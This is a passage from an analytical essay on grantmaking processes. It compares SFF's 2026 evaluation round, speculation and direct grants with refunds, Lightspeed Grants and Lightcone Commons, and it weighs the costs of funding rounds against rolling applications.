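Stein-Perlman was an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2026 round, which put the process under heavy strain. SFF planned for twelve evaluators, the same number as in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), while the number of proposals rose from about 120 to about 200. Six evaluators were planned for a main track worth $10 million to $20 million, and three for each of two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness.

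The organisers told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. Spread evenly, that would have allowed 15 minutes for each proposal in 2025 and nine in 2026, including meetings. Evaluators only had to skim all the proposals and form opinions on at least 50, but Stein-Perlman reported that the required tasks alone took much more than 30 hours. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which allows about 20 seconds per application.

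Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, gave a similar account. Mowshowitz was taking part for the fourth time and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt very short of time, and has sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours on a round. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody could keep more than 200 applications in their head, and that "the process was clearly breaking down". Mowshowitz thought Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms were valid but still had a positive view of SFF overall. Another evaluator from the same round also endorsed the criticisms.

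Many of those criticisms have little to do with rounds. Stein-Perlman complained of buggy software that deleted changes and made it hard to move between applications, but a rolling funder with the same software would have had the same problems. The organisers checked their records and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. They said a bug that stopped people finishing the skimming task had affected three proposals, and that they had fixed it within a day of hearing about it. They also corrected Stein-Perlman's claim that AI had named the proposals, explaining that staff had chosen the names by hand.

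A funding round can also use a short form. Lightcone Commons decides in rounds and asks only four questions. Stein-Perlman called SFF's form exceptionally long, thought it put off promising applicants, and did not read any application in full. The organisers replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete for evaluators' attention. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, though repetitive.

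Some of the trouble came from how SFF chooses and prepares its evaluators. Many were new to the work and had little training, and Stein-Perlman thought several had drawn curves that didn't match their own views. One experienced evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. A commenter who might have been that evaluator said the figure made more sense in context. Because the evaluators change from round to round, nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. SFF could keep its rounds and hire permanent staff to do that.

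The five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions is more clearly a drawback of the way SFF runs its round. Stein-Perlman pointed out that facts and plans change in that time, and that many projects can't start or grow until they have money for at least a year. The organisers answered that speculation grants, which individuals can approve before the round ends, had provided more than $8 million in April and May. But rounds can be shorter. ACX Grants scheduled 47 days and received more than three times as many applications as SFF, though its largest announced grant was $150,000 and it used a much simpler process.

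A fixed deadline also helped at least one applicant. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes applying to SFF early and hearing from a main-track evaluator that the project description was too abstract. SFF lets people edit submitted applications, so the applicant rewrote the description before the deadline. A funder deciding on applications as they arrived might have rejected the first version, unless it routinely gave feedback before deciding.

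The growth in applications is harder to deal with, because it weakens the main argument for rounds. Evaluators can compare projects side by side only if they can remember them, and Mowshowitz found that 200 was too many. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own areas, as Mowshowitz planned to do. That should make the work manageable, but no single evaluator will have compared the whole batch. The funders will have to make some of those comparisons when they decide how much money each evaluator should direct.

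## The case for rounds with a fast channel

Hepburn wanted separate funders for urgent projects. Three programmes backed by Jaan Tallinn have tried to serve urgent and ordinary applicants together. Each gives some trusted people their own budgets, which they can spend on a project without waiting for the round or needing anyone else to agree. The project can still compete in the next round, and if it wins money there, the person who funded it early gets that amount back to spend again. SFF calls these early payments speculation grants, Lightspeed Grants called them venture grants, and Lightcone Commons calls them direct grants.

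If this works, urgent projects get money in days or weeks, and evaluators still compare most of the spending side by side.

### How the refund works

Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000, and the project then wins $50,000 in the next round. The first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the other $40,000 goes to the project, so the early grant was an advance on the award. If the project wins nothing, it keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget is normally $10,000 smaller.

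| Round's award | Refund to grantor | Further money to project | Project's total | Grantor's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | unchanged |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | unchanged |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 | down $4,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | down $10,000 |

The project always ends up with the larger of the two amounts, so it can start work knowing the minimum it will get. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka describes this as insurance against being turned down in the round and expects it to let people take more risks.

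Refunds also let a small budget fund more grants when rounds are frequent. If a grantor starts with $100,000, spends everything available before each quarterly round, and gets 90% of that spending refunded each time, they make about $344,000 of grants in a year and have about $66,000 left. With 60% refunds, they make about $218,000 of grants and have about $13,000 left. With one round a year, the grantor would spend $100,000 at either refund rate, and funders would take much longer to learn whose choices the evaluators agreed with.

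### What the refund rewards

A grantor keeps their budget by finding projects that the round would have funded anyway and paying them sooner. This saves those projects time and costs the funders nothing extra. But it also gives grantors a reason to predict the evaluators' opinions when they should be using their own, because a grantor who backs a project the evaluators dislike loses budget even if the grantor is right. The main reason to let individuals act alone is that they may notice something others have missed.

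The S-Process makes this less of a problem, because one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded. The grantor only has to expect that at least one evaluator will like the project.

Grants for trials are harder to refund. A $10,000 pilot that shows an idea doesn't work may save funders from wasting $200,000 on the full project. But the round's evaluators have no reason to give more money to a failed idea, so the grantor gets no refund for a useful grant. A similar problem arises when a small project is finished before the round, unless evaluators are willing to award money for work already done.

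Funders can correct for this manually. Habryka encourages them to increase the budgets of grantors whose grants turn out to be highly impactful, and to refund part of the cost when a project only just misses the cut. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lightspeed Grants planned to assess the value of every venture grant directly in each round and raise or lower the grantor's budget accordingly. This is fairer to a good pilot with a bad result, but it takes evaluators more work.

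Larger bonuses can make grantors favour long shots. With only a refund, a grantor can never get back more than $10,000, so a project certain to win a modest award is a better bet than one with a small chance of a huge award. If funders also add $50,000 to the budget of anyone who backs an outstanding success, a project with a one-in-five chance of such a success, and no award otherwise, would on average add $2,000 to the grantor's budget. With a $20,000 bonus, the same project would on average cost the grantor $4,000. Funders who think a few exceptional projects matter most may want the larger bonus, but they should expect more failures.

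These incentives may be weak. Grantmakers don't lose their own money when a grant fails, and many probably care more about the projects than about the size of next year's budget.

Personal ties may be a bigger worry. In late November, Young (2026) asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* what Lightcone Commons could learn from 2022, when the FTX Future Fund gave budgets to individual regrantors. Young had heard second-hand, without details, about groups of friends performing for regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor choosing people they found attractive. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the major mistakes were things people had failed to do. Chen also questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting relationships in the community. Manifund names its regrantors publicly.

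A refund does little to prevent favouritism. The evaluators can decline to refund a grant to the grantor's friend, but by then the friend has the money. And if the friend's project is good enough to win an award, the grantor loses nothing. Lightcone Commons lets each funder choose how thoroughly direct grants are checked before they go out. The funder can review each one, have staff run through a simple checklist, or let the grantor send money as soon as possible. If the funder reviews each grant, the money can't go out until the funder gets to it.

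### Quick approvals and slow rejections

SFF's speculation grants show that individuals can move a lot of money this way. The grants provided at least $8 million in April and May 2026, or at least 40% of the planned budget for the round's main track.

SFF says most applicants for speculation grants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and a charity typically gets the money around two months after the request. That is much faster than the main round, which takes six to eight months from launch to recommendations. But it is slow compared with BlueDot's rapid grants, and probably too slow for someone with an offer that expires in two weeks.

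SFF also gives no date by which an applicant can expect an answer. It notifies unsuccessful applicants only after the round's deadline for speculation grants. Someone who has heard nothing for six weeks can't tell whether the grantors have all decided against the project or one is about to approve it. This kind of fast channel tends to produce quick approvals and slow rejections, because any one grantor can approve a project but a rejection requires all of them to decline it. Many applicants need quick rejections too. A charity deciding whether to renew an employee's contract can look elsewhere for money if it knows that SFF won't provide any.

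SFF says applicants to the fast channel generally have the best chance of approval while a round is under way. If rounds are annual, a project that needs money between them may find fewer grantors considering applications.

Besides meeting urgent needs, a speculation grant guarantees a project a place in the round. Evaluators can also bring in an application without one, but must then evaluate it themselves. Habryka was glad of this exception but wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that a speculation grant was optional "in any meaningful way".

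SFF needs some sort of filter, since the applications overwhelmed Mowshowitz in 2026 even after SFF had removed those without an initial endorsement. But using quick grants as the filter gives projects with no urgent need a reason to apply for them, which adds to the grantors' queue. It also makes the refund a weaker test of a grantor's judgement, because funding a project gets it in front of the evaluators and so improves the grantor's chance of a refund.

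### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants made applicants a firmer promise in 2023. Anyone who ticked a box and briefly explained why their request was urgent would get a response within 14 days. Everyone else would hear in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. This was more useful to applicants than a promise to consider their requests, because it meant they would hear back even if they were rejected.

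The fast funding came from SFF's speculation grantors, who could spend their existing balances on Lightspeed applicants. Ticking the box had no downside for applicants, so the organisers had to trust them not to claim urgency falsely. They said capacity was limited and asked people to opt in only if a faster answer would help them substantially. A higher bar for urgent requests, such as the one the Long-Term Future Fund set in 2025, discourages false claims but also excludes good projects that are urgent.

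The ordinary schedule was ambitious. The round drew about 600 requests for around $150 million, and Lightspeed had about five evaluators and less than a month between the deadline and the start of August. An even split with one reader per application would have given each evaluator about 120.

Lightspeed announced a budget of $5 million but recommended far more. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund later included $9.62 million of Lightspeed recommendations in its own total for the second half of 2023. That was still only about 6% of what applicants had asked for. The extra money doesn't show that applicants heard back on time.

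Habryka hoped that in later rounds most applicants would get an answer within two weeks. Lightcone Infrastructure expected to run more rounds, with bigger budgets, but did not repeat the programme. It launched Lightcone Commons three years later.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons mainly adds a standing ranking to the S-Process. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only funder, then updates the ranking as new applications come in. An application in January therefore competes with those the evaluator ranked in October and still remembers. Evaluators don't have to start from nothing each time, as SFF's changing panels largely do.

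This takes more of the evaluators' time over a year. Habryka tells them to expect at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 each round. With four rounds, that is 120 to 170 hours in the first year, compared with the 30 that SFF officially expects for its annual round. In return, evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. If funders directed $20 million this way in a round and paid the full fee, the evaluators would share $400,000. Payment on this scale might help evaluators work steadily all year, which the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers struggled to do. It also gives evaluators a reason to persuade funders to trust them, which only partly overlaps with judging projects well.

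Staff read each application when it arrives and give it ratings of one to five stars to help evaluators choose which ones to consider. A commenter asked whether this would let staff preferences influence which applications get funded. Evaluators don't have to follow the ratings, but an evaluator with hundreds of applications and 20 hours will probably start with the highest-rated ones.

Projects can enter a Lightcone Commons round without a direct grant, so the fast channel can focus on projects that need money soon. Habryka warned that direct grants would be limited in the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. If that happens, the round would mainly decide how much more each project should get and which grantors had chosen well. As with SFF, though, only projects that appeal to a grantor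 get a quick answer, and the rest wait for the round.

Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Tallinn provisionally offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provisionally offered about $5 million. The other tentative pledges came to a little over $9 million, so Tallinn's condition would be met even if some of those funders dropped out.

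Lightcone Commons had decided the round by mid-November, so it missed its October date by at most about three weeks, if at all. Funders have two months to send the money, so some successful applicants could still be waiting in early December without any funder missing a deadline.

### Whether applicants wait two months or five

When Habryka announced the programme, a commenter objected that a round every three months, with decisions two months after the deadline, would leave people waiting two to five months. The commenter thought this was slower than other major grantmakers and much slower than funding for start-ups.

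Habryka replied that Lightcone Commons was closing applications early only for the first round, because a fixed pool made it easier to get started. After that, he said, the average wait would be about two months, and direct grants would be much faster. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds, probably in the first quarter of 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks. He expected Lightcone Commons to become by far the fastest funder of its size.

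The commenter described the published schedule correctly. Habryka had announced that people who missed the August deadline would hear around 23 January 2027, so anyone who applied the day after the deadline would wait five months. To cut the average wait from three and a half months to two with quarterly rounds, Lightcone Commons would have to make its decisions roughly two weeks after each deadline.

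With monthly rounds, applicants would wait about 15 days on average for the next deadline, so an average of three weeks from application to decision would leave only six days after the deadline to decide. An average of two weeks would be impossible if decisions came after the deadline, unless many people applied just before it. Evaluators would therefore have to do most of their reading as applications came in.

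The funders would have to be just as quick. At the end of a round, whenever one funder changes a budget or allocation, all the others get a chance to respond, and nothing is final until everyone has approved. If they keep making changes without reaching agreement, Habryka can propose a compromise or remove a funder. Large donors may tolerate this four times a year, but twelve times a year would be easier if most of them chose their evaluators in advance and didn't get involved in individual projects.

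Direct grants are the more convincing part of Habryka's answer, because they don't depend on all these people finishing at the same time. But they help only applicants a grantor chooses.

### When rounds become almost rolling

The shorter the gap between rounds, the less they differ from rolling applications. Suppose a funder receives 240 applications spread evenly through the year.

| Rounds | Applications in each | Average wait for a deadline |
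|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 240 | 6 months |
| Quarterly | 60 | 6 weeks |
| Monthly | 20 | 15 days |
| Weekly | 4 or 5 | 3 to 4 days |

An evaluator can remember 20 applications much more easily than 240. But the best project in one month's batch may be worse than the fifth-best in the next, so the funder again has to guess how much money to hold back. A standing ranking helps because evaluators can compare each new project with earlier ones and learn what a typical month brings. They still can't compare a new project with applications that haven't arrived.

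Frequent rounds also bring back the year-round work that wore down the Long-Term Future Fund. Monthly rounds at least put that work on a schedule, and an evaluator who is busy in March can skip that round and return in April.

Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals reached a similar compromise by adding a fixed deadline to rolling decisions. Someone who applied on the last day, 23 October, would hear by 18 December. Astralis allowed itself eight weeks for each decision, so it could hold a borderline application for a while and compare it with others that came in. But it had to decide on applications sent more than eight weeks before the deadline without seeing the whole field.
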